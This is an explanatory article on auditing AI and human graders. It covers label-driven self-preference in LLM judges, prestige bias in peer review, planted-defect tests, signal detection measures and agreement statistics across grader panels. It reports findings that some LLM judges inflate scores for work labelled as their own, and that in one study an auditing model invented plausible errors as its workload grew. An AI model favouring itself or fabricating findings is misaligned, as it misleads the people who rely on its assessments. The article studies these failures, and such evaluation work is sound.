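All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how those scores compared with the unlabelled ones. These five show the range:

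| Judge | Change when labelled "your own" | Change when labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The scores that Claude and GPT-5.5 give differ between labels by almost the same amount, about 0.3 points. Only a comparison with the blind score shows that Claude inflates scores for its own work, while GPT-5.5 marks down other models' work.

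That comparison is a little less reliable than the gap itself. The labelled requests also included a statement that somebody had earlier chosen these constraints as the most useful for a story, and the blind request did not. This extra wording may have moved both labelled scores in the same direction, which seems possible for Llama. A café auditor can avoid the problem by changing only the author between the blind and labelled requests, for example by having the blind request refer to "a memo written earlier".

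To test whether labels also matter for real prose, Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to even out the style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The overall shift is about 2% of the scale's range, much smaller than the 7% for the story selections. The drop in feasibility shows that the label did not simply raise every score, which an auditor who recorded only the overall score would have missed.

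### Famous and unknown authors

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) tested human graders for this kind of bias by resubmitting 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The resubmitted articles carried invented author names and institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the articles were resubmissions. Nine articles went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

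The study, famous as evidence of bias towards prestige, lacks a comparison in which the same articles were sent back under their original names. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If reviewers were so inconsistent that a published article did no better than any other, the chance of at least eight rejections out of nine would be about 44%, whatever names appeared on the articles. That much inconsistency would be extreme, but some inconsistency is well documented. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a large AI conference which implied that a second round of selection would accept only 38–64% of the papers accepted in the first.

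In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers favour a prominent author. The economist Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the main comparison, the invitations named no author, so that the name could not affect who agreed to take part. Each reviewer then received a manuscript showing only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

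Rejection was recommended by 22.6% of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48.2% of those who saw no name, and 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's. As in the café example, comparing each named group with the blind group separates the two effects. The famous name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and the unknown name raised it by about 17. Each figure comes from at least 100 reviews, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the results cover only one paper and one pair of names.

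Tomkins and colleagues studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Each paper normally had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Among papers that the blind reviewers had scored equally, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who saw the names by 1.63. A top university multiplied the odds by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive score, a famous author would raise that chance to about 35% and a top company to about 41%.

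These estimates may be too high. They use the blind reviewers' scores as the measure of quality, but two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors' papers are better in ways that two blind scores often miss, reviewers who saw the names would rate them higher without any bias. An auditor with similar data can avoid relying on blind scores as a measure of quality:

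name effect = (named score − blind score for famous authors' papers) − (named score − blind score for other papers)

Each bracket compares scores for the same papers, so quality cancels out. But the reviewers in this experiment also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see the names favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in their interests as well as in whether they could see the names.

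The effect of prestige is not always large. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts with different countries and universities attached. The researchers found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. Readers may infer less from a country or university than from the name of a Nobel laureate.

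These effects are not always biases. If the standard is how likely the results are to be true, the author's name is relevant, because a reviewer who can't rerun an experiment may reasonably take the author's record as evidence that the results are sound. Under the café owner's standard, any shift is a bias.

### Hiding the author

An auditor who finds a label effect can remove the labels. Warning the judge is a poor substitute. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's and used a panel of other models to decide which votes were justified. A reminder about self-preference corrected none of the model's unjustified votes for its own summaries and reversed all of the justified ones. Altering the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of the unjustified votes but also overturned many sound ones. The study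 tested one small, old model, but the result shows why an auditor should check whether a correction also changes good verdicts.

Removing the name may not hide the author. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. A judge that prefers its own phrasing can favour its own text without identifying the author, because removing the name leaves the phrasing unchanged.

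The auditor can test for this by having a model that wrote none of the memos rewrite them all in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the proposals. If the café judge's own memos lead by 0.5 points before the rewriting and 0.2 after it, wording probably accounts for some of the lead. But the lead may also have shrunk because the rewriting improved the other model's memos more, so the auditor needs readers to check the quality of both sets before attributing the 0.3-point drop to self-preference.

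## Planting defects the grader ought to notice

A judge that ignores padding, layout and authorship may also ignore things that should count, such as a monthly rent of £4,000 entered as £400. A single directional test can expose such a failure. To learn how often it happens, and in whose work, an auditor plants defects in many memos:

1. Take a memo that people who know the trade consider sound.
2. Make one change that should cost points under the standard. With two changes, the auditor couldn't tell which one the judge had noticed.
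3. Have the judge grade both versions in separate requests, without mentioning that either may contain a flaw.
4. Count a catch only if the judge marks down the flawed version alone.

A judge that gives scores catches a defect if its score falls by more than the tolerance ε. Under the fourth step, a judge that lists faults gets no credit for general suspicion. For example, a judge that questions the rent in every memo will also question it in the flawed memo without having noticed the defect.

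*LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The researchers planted errors in a guide that a coding agent had to follow, and counted an error as detected only if the agent called it a defect, named the relation it affected and proposed a correction. They also edited any explanatory text that would have given the error away. The café auditor needs to remove such clues too. If the auditor cuts the rent to £400 but leaves £4,000 in the total, a judge can catch the error by adding up the column, without considering whether £400 a month is a plausible rent for a shop.

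### Choosing defects for open-ended work

Most readers can agree that a story contradicts itself, even though nobody can prove that a story is good. Other flaws of this kind include a plan that exceeds the client's budget and advice that leaves out a risk the client mentioned. The auditor can check each flaw against the story or the client's brief.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted contradictions in short stories such as fairy tales and legends. An AI model splits a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It picks one that matters moderately to the plot and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. Their program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if the miller's daughter can't read in the first act, she may now read a letter in the third.

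The severity of the defects matters too, because any judge will pass if they are all obvious. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, at three levels of severity (subtle, clear and blatant). A subtle numerical error was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100. Detection rose with severity for almost all of the twelve AI reviewers tested. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that the levels are comparable only within one type of error.

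A similar scale for open-ended work might look like this:

| Defect | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in a plot | A scar moves from the left hand to the right | A character who can't read solves the crime by reading a letter | A character who died in the first act makes the arrest |
| Plan for a client with £60,000 | Costs come to £62,000 | Costs come to £75,000 | Costs come to £200,000 |
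| Client's lease ends in eight months | The memo mentions the lease but not when it ends | The memo never mentions the lease | The memo relies on five more years of profit from the same premises |

Omissions are worth planting because they are hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the AI models, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting information such as the sentence explaining how the main measurement was calculated. The best system caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. An auditor who only inserts mistakes may therefore overrate a grader of advice memos, because the worst flaw in a memo may be a risk it leaves out.

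### Confirming the defects

A planted change may not deserve a penalty. Ahuja and colleagues cite a contradiction that occurs naturally in the Sherlock Holmes stories, where the location of Dr Watson's war wound varies. An editor could reasonably decline to mark the stories down for it. When Ahuja and colleagues planted contradictions themselves and used an AI filter to remove the obvious failures, people accepted only about 70% of the rest.

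The people confirming a defect should see both versions with the change marked, and say whether the change warrants a lower score under the standard. This is much easier than finding the flaw unaided. When nine students of English judged whether a story contained a contradiction, they were right 76% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. A flaw that unaided readers miss may still be real, but a grader that misses it does no worse than they do.

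Summary statistics can't replace this reading. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a fault in a set of AI-generated test items that larger samples, replication and a controlled experiment did not reveal. The researchers found it only when they read the items by hand.

Planted defects can also show whether human reviewers are paying attention. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of engineering problems and had three experts in each of five branches review its templates. Each expert's pile of 30 templates contained four that the researchers had deliberately broken, and every expert rejected all four.

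### Harmless edits

A judge that lowered its score after any change would catch every planted defect. To rule this out, the auditor also makes harmless edits of the same size and counts the *false alarms*, the cases where the judge marks those down. If the defect was deleting the paragraph about the lease, the matching harmless edit would be deleting a paragraph that repeated an earlier one.

Untouched originals are a weaker control, because a judge may react to traces of editing instead of the flaw. Ahuja and colleagues used unmodified stories as controls, so a model could have scored well by noticing the join between the original first act and the rewritten ones. Originals can also contain flaws. Their best detector reported contradictions in 14% of one set of human-written stories and 31% of another, and some of these may have been real.

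The judge should not be told that it is being used to find errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model asked to find planted absurdities in academic documents began to invent plausible ones as its workload grew. Counting only the planted absurdities that the model found would not have revealed this.

### Which defects judges miss

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. Its benchmark, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers to a wide range of questions. Of these, 1,884 have a defect from one of 22 categories, and 516 have only harmless edits. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and most of the alterations, and 17 graduate students checked the planted defects.

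The same model then acted as a judge, giving a score and an explanation. The table compares its results with and without a rubric.

| Share of cases | Score and explanation | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects in long-form writing | 57% | 85% |
| Missed factual defects | 54% | 73% |
| Missed failures to follow instructions | 57% | 80% |
| Missed defects in reasoning | 25% | 33% |
| Harmless edits that changed the score | 29% | 4% |

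In long-form writing, the judge without a rubric missed 10% of the defects that made an answer incoherent, but 75% of those that scrambled its chronological or logical order. With the rubric, it missed all 71 scrambled answers. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current judges. But they show why an auditor should report each category separately. An average over all 22 categories would hide the fact that the judge with the rubric never penalised scrambled order, which is itself a bias if the standard includes order.

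Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the flaw but the score stayed the same, so an auditor should read the explanations too. A judge that mentions a flaw without deducting for it may only need clearer instructions about penalties.

Newer models still miss some defects that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Gull and colleagues planted one error in each of 120 sound solutions to engineering problems. Sixty contained a slip in a single digit, and the other sixty misstated a rule or formula but left every number correct. In one solution, the hydraulic radius of a channel (its cross-sectional area divided by its wetted perimeter) appeared as *R* = *A*/*P* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864. The planted version read *R* = *P*/*A* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864, which inverts the formula but leaves the calculation correct.

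Each judge saw the planted step and, separately, the untouched one. A catch required it to flag the planted step alone.

| Judge | Digit slips caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an untouched step. MiMo's second total is smaller because some of its calls returned no reply.

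A lenient engineer might treat the inverted formula as a typing error because the calculation is right, so part of the gap could reflect what the judges count as an error. When Gull and colleagues also counted steps that a judge had labelled "Other" instead of choosing an error category, the best result for misstated rules rose to 33 of 60, still lower than any judge's result for digit slips.

The café auditor can plant the same kind of defect. A memo might define the break-even point as the fixed costs *multiplied* by the profit on each coffee, but then correctly divide £9,000 by £3 to get 3,000 coffees. A judge that only checks the arithmetic will pass it, and an owner who follows the stated rule next month will multiply £9,000 by £3 and get a meaningless 27,000.

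### Sensitivity and strictness

A grader can catch most planted defects because it recognizes them or because it marks down nearly every answer. On FBI, Llama 3 70B missed 1–5% of the defects in each ability category when it could compare the answers with a reference, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the answers with harmless edits.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the share of defects caught (the *hit rate*) and *F* is the false-alarm rate:

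sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes about −1.28. Sensitivity is zero for a judge that marks down flawed and harmless versions equally often, and rises as the judge separates them better. The criterion *c* shows how much evidence the judge needs before it deducts points, and is positive if the judge is reluctant to deduct and negative if it deducts readily.

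These formulas reverse one of FBI's conclusions. Doddapaneni and colleagues judged from the miss rates that GPT-4-Turbo performed better without a rubric. Over all four abilities, it lowered its score for about 51% of the defects without the rubric and 33% with it. But the false-alarm rates were 29% and 4%, so *d′* was about 0.6 without the rubric and 1.3 with it. The rubric made the judge better at telling a flaw from a harmless edit, but much more reluctant to deduct points (*c* rose from about 0.3 to 1.1). The rubric's scale ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room for small penalties. The 29% and 4% include scores that rose after a harmless edit, but *d′* is still higher with the rubric even if half of the changes were rises.

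*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that reluctance to report defects and poor sensitivity to them need different remedies. A judge that detects defects well but is reluctant to report them may need only a finer scale or a firmer instruction. If the judge has poor sensitivity, stricter instructions will only trade missed defects for false alarms.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses the common fix of adding 0.5 to each count before calculating the rates. A judge with no false alarms in 50 harmless edits then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 51, or about 1%.

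### When the same defect is missed more often in some work

Suppose the auditor plants one defect in each of assistant A's 100 memos and each of assistant B's 100 memos, then makes one harmless edit to a fresh copy of each. The judge catches 60 of the defects in A's memos and 75 of those in B's. It marks down 10% of the harmless edits for both. Then

*d′* for A = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, or about 1.5

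*d′* for B = 0.67 − (−1.28) = 1.95, or about 2.0

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor compares the two hit rates, using the overall rate of 67.5% to estimate the noise:

*z* = (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.675 × 0.325 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.15 ÷ 0.066, or about 2.3

A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference in *d′* is less certain because it also depends on the false-alarm rates. With only 100 harmless edits per assistant, its *z* is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. The auditor would need about 500 harmless edits per assistant to bring *z* near 2.

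Grading the same memos again won't supply the missing evidence if the judge gives the same grades each time. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The runs were three attempts at each of 24 cases, and the three attempts always agreed, so the researchers calculated the margin of error from 24 cases. This gave a range of 80–99% for the detection rate.

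A gap in detection can bias a comparison even when the judge has no preference, conscious or not, for either author. Suppose every memo naturally contains one flaw of this kind, which should lower its score by 2 points. If the judge misses 40% of A's flaws and 25% of B's, A's average is 0.8 points too high and B's is 0.5 too high. This gives A an undeserved advantage of 0.3 points, half of the 0.6-point gap between the assistants' original scores.

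Before blaming the judge, the auditor should check that the defects are equally easy to notice in both sets of memos. A's memos are 400 words longer, and flaws are harder to notice in longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model that Ahuja and colleagues tested on short stories, fell from 76% to 56% accuracy when the average length rose from 731 words to 2,703. If people also miss more defects in A's memos, length is affecting the judge much as it affects them. A's scores would still be too high, but shortening the memos or grading them in parts might fix the problem.

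In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) looked for gaps of this kind between languages. A program damaged good answers in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then chose between the good and damaged versions, seeing each pair in both orders. It picked the good one 83.5% of the time in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. It chose the same answer in both orders for 67% of the Hindi pairs but only 48% of the Swahili ones.

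Developers who used this judge to compare chatbots in Swahili would miss many real differences in quality. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used one judge and only ten original answers per language, and nobody checked the damage by hand. The damage may also have been unequal across languages, since the program finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. KC also reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the published scores of 0.714 and 0.550 are only 16 points apart.

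Zubeldia and colleagues found a larger gap with much stronger models. They planted errors in papers' descriptions of cited work. Three systems, two running Claude Opus 4.7 and one running GPT-5.5, caught 18–27% of these errors in astrophysics and 58–60% in machine learning. The researchers suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. If so, astrophysicists can misdescribe a source with less risk of a penalty. But a different AI model planted the errors in each field, so the errors may not have been equally hard to spot.

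### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted defects can also suggest how many natural flaws a grader has overlooked. Harlan Mills proposed this method, called *error seeding*, for computer programs in 1972. The estimate is

total natural flaws = natural flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found

Suppose an auditor plants 20 flaws in a batch of memos. The grader finds 15 of them, or 75%, along with 30 natural flaws that people confirm. The batch then has an estimated 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 natural flaws, so the grader missed about 10.

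The estimate depends on planted and natural flaws being equally easy to find, an assumption that *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) states. If the judge finds only 30% of natural flaws, the batch has 100 of them and the judge has missed 70.

The error can be much larger than that. Earlier studies had found that software for checking spreadsheets caught roughly 50–80% of planted errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) tested two such programs on 97 errors that students had made naturally. Five assessors each judged whether each program had usefully flagged each error, and they said yes in 5 of 970 cases, or about 0.5%. The programs therefore usefully flagged at most five of the 97 errors, about 5%. People working without the programs found 56%.

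Most of the students' errors came from a wrong plan, such as misunderstanding what to calculate, and the resulting formula could look normal. Earlier researchers had mostly planted the kinds of errors that the software was built to find. The size of the contrast is uncertain, because Aurigemma and Panko left out the programs' mapping features and cite another study in which software tools found most of the errors in business spreadsheets. Still, a bad business memo is also more likely to come from a wrong plan than from a mistyped number.

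Some software researchers are more optimistic. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) defends simple planted faults with the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests which expose simple faults will also expose complex ones. On this view, the number of planted faults that testing misses is a good guide to which program has more real faults left. The hypothesis is plausible for code, where one wrong symbol can break everything that depends on it. There is little reason to expect that a grader that notices a mistyped rent will also notice a naive view of the competition.

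Better matching would help. Litvak suggests correcting for each type of error separately, so that if judges catch 10% of a type, the auditor multiplies the number they found by ten. This fails for a type that no judge ever catches, because the auditor would be dividing by a catch rate of zero.

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws remain by comparing what several inspectors find independently, so it requires no planted defects. Less overlap between their findings suggests that more flaws remain. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), useful estimates need at least four inspectors. If the inspectors share a blind spot, their findings will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

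### Flaws that cannot be planted

Planting a defect works when a small change makes an answer worse and nearly everyone agrees that it does. It works less well for faults like dullness, because a dull essay may not contain any single sentence that someone could correct.

*What is Good?* (2026) comes closest to planting dullness. Researchers removed literary features from passages by writers such as Woolf and Orwell and measured how far an AI model's quality scores fell. Simplifying the vocabulary made little difference. Flattening the sentence structure lowered the scores more than any other single change, and removing all the features together lowered them by 5.6 points. Removing the author's voice lowered the scores for Woolf but not for Orwell, which may be good judgment, since Woolf's prose could depend more on its voice.

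This model could distinguish fine prose from a damaged copy of it. An editor's task is harder, because naturally dull writing is often fluent and competent, with nothing identifiable missing.

Weak judgment is hard to plant for a different reason. An auditor can easily reverse a memo's recommendation, but a poor adviser is more likely to weigh the right facts slightly wrongly, perhaps by worrying more about an unlikely rent rise than a likely shortage of staff. If the auditor plants that mistake, experienced café owners may disagree about whether the memo got worse, and the auditor then doesn't know what score to expect from the grader. Keeping only the changes that nine owners in ten think made the memo worse would restore agreement but remove most of the hard cases.

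Originality depends on what other people have already written, so editing one story is only a crude test of whether a judge can recognise it. If an auditor replaced a fresh image with a cliché, a judge might penalise the cliché and still be unable to tell an original story from a conventional one. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by humans and by AI about equally on most of 11 qualities, but an LLM judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities. A judge that scores stories this way could still catch every contradiction planted in a plot.

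*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) interprets a model's preferences between stories only if the model passed a competence check. In a pilot, the check worked when models were asked which story was "better" but failed when they were asked which was more "creative". The researchers switched the check to "better", so passing it was no evidence that a model could recognise creativity.

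## Comparing graders with one another

An auditor can always give the same essay to another grader, even when studying a quality such as dullness that nobody can plant in an essay. This requires no editing, so it can't accidentally change the essay's quality. However, agreement between the two graders is hard to interpret.

### Subtracting one grader's score from another's

Suppose two judges score the same café memo. Judges differ in generosity as well as in their biases, so the earlier model needs another term, *a*, for the points a judge adds to every memo:

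*s*₁ = *q* + *a*₁ + *b*₁*x* + *e*₁

*s*₂ = *q* + *a*₂ + *b*₂*x* + *e*₂

The memo's quality *q* is the same in both lines, so subtracting removes it:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)*x* + leftover noise

This leaves only the difference between the judges' biases. If judge 1 adds 0.15 points per hundred words and judge 2 adds 0.05, the gap between their scores grows by 0.1 points per hundred words. The auditor learns that the judges treat length differently, but would see the same pattern if judge 1 ignored length and judge 2 deducted 0.1. If both judges add 0.15, the gap doesn't change with length, and the comparison misses the bias. Padding a memo would reveal the shared bias, because both scores would rise.

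Differences in generosity are easy to correct if the graders score the same memos, or random samples of them, because the auditor can subtract each grader's average. But comparing graders with one another can't reveal severity that they all share, because it cancels out. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human raters on seven sets of essays, dialogues and written answers. On six of the seven, three LLM judges and a decision model called Jev all scored the work lower on average than people did.

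### Two committees, the same papers

Human graders often disagree, even when they are experts following the same instructions. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the 2021 experiment. Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99, neither accepted 580, and they disagreed on 203.

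The committees therefore agreed on 77% of the papers. That overstates their consistency, because most submissions fail, and two committees that drew lots would also agree on most of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One committee accepted 23.4% of the papers and the other 22.1%. By chance, both would accept 0.234 × 0.221 = 5.2% and both would reject 0.766 × 0.779 = 59.7%, so chance agreement is 64.9%. The observed agreement was 77.0%, so kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) ÷ (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is slightly too high, because it includes 118 papers, out of 580, that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, kappa is 0.31.

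About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyse the first experiment, from 2014, whose results give a kappa of 0.33. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

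score = paper's quality + reviewer's generosity + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Differences in reviewers' generosity were a minor problem, with a variance of 0.24. The rest of the variation was split almost equally between a part that reviewers shared (1.28) and a part peculiar to each reviewer (1.27).

Cortes and Lawrence call the shared half "objective quality", but in the model it is only whatever a paper's reviewers have in common. They warn that consistency doesn't imply correctness, and give the example of two committees that both accept papers with long reference lists. Such committees would agree perfectly, and the number of references would count as quality in the model.

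Cortes and Lawrence's figures suggest that the shared half reflects something besides quality. If reviewers' personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. The model's prediction of 0.50, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as a good match for this result, applies to two single reviewers rather than two committees. Reviewers on the same committee apparently agreed with each other more than with reviewers on the other committee, perhaps because they discussed the paper.

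Disagreement also has a benefit, because graders who make different mistakes don't mark down the same type of work every time. Cortes and Lawrence therefore caution against trying to remove the subjective part of reviewing. This caution would matter even more for fiction than for research papers.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with experts

LLM judges often agree with one another more than human experts do. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare pairs of anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. They made about 3,000 comparisons, each on five criteria. The researchers then had one LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, assess a sample of 500 comparisons and checked how often it agreed with another, DeepSeek V3.2.

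| Criterion | Two experts agree | Two LLM judges agree | LLM judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

On three of the five criteria, the models agreed with each other more than the experts did. The paper reports in its text that the experts agreed more on structure and research suggestions, but its figures show the opposite.

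The last column slightly understates the judge's performance, because the judge had to pick a winner and got only half credit whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both reviews. The rankings show the disagreement more clearly. The experts ranked reviews written by people first among ten sources, ahead of GPT-5.2, while Qwen ranked GPT-5.2 first and people eighth. An auditor who had only the two models' verdicts would have seen 75% agreement and might have trusted the result.

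The conflict alone shows only that the two groups have different tastes. The experts' judgments deserve more weight here because the standard was usefulness to a researcher, and the experts agreed strongly with one another about that. When Zhao and colleagues gave the judge suitable examples of expert decisions, the correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79, so at least some of the shared error was correctable.

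Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on all seven of their sets. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On essays by English learners, the AI judges' average agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels. Shared severity could explain part of this, since judges that all mark one level too low will agree with one another but not with the label. But the judges also shared specific mistakes. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

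### Estimating reliability without labels

Simple agreement treats every grader as equally good. Some statistical models go further and estimate each grader's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It treats the correct verdicts as unknown and finds them by repetition:

1. Guess the correct verdict on each item, for instance by majority vote.
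2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each grader mistakes one verdict for another.
3. Guess the verdicts again, giving more weight to graders with fewer estimated errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three judges label memos "sound" or "unsound". Each is as accurate on sound memos as on unsound ones, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies,

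2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of memos, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.64. If judge 1 is better than chance, its accuracy must be 90%. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 both go by length, always give the same verdict, and are right 70% of the time. Judge 3 reads carefully, is right 90% of the time, and agrees with each of the other two on 66% of the memos. The formula estimates the accuracy of judges 1 and 2 at 100% and that of judge 3 at only 66%. The method requires graders' errors to be independent once the correct verdict is fixed, and it fails badly when they aren't.

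Real panels often don't meet this condition. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried Dawid and Skene's method on nine LLM judges. The method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on one set of questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

A newer model handles comparisons between pairs. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each AI system *i* a quality score *s*ᵢ and each judge *k* a sharpness γₖ:

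Pr(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

If two assistants' scores differ by 1, a judge with a sharpness of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a sharpness of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The method finds the scores and sharpnesses that best fit all the votes, which automatically gives less sharp judges less influence. It improved agreement with human preferences on several benchmarks. In simulations, the usual model, which treats all judges as equally sharp, produced biased estimates, and its margins of error shrank around them as votes accumulated.

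The new model has a similar weakness. It assumes that all the judges' votes reflect one ranking, some more closely than others, and that each vote is an independent draw. If four of the five café judges reward length, the ranking that best fits the votes will partly be a ranking by length. The model will then estimate a low sharpness for the fifth judge, which ignores length, and give its votes less weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues say that sharpness is relative to the estimated ranking and doesn't measure correctness.

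Their uniqueness theorem has an even more serious limit, because reversing the sign of every score and every sharpness leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the votes whether a panel prefers better or worse work. The method resolves this by assuming that every sharpness is positive.

### How many graders a panel is worth

If the errors are not independent, the auditor needs to know how much they overlap. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two graders are wrong on the same items. Suppose *k* graders have errors with the same variance σ² and a mean correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

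(σ² ÷ *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The average of *n* independent graders would have an error variance of σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the panel's effective number:

effective number of graders = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean error correlation)

If the correlation ρ is 0, every grader counts in full, and if it is 1, the whole panel counts as one grader. The effective number of graders can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand graders count as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

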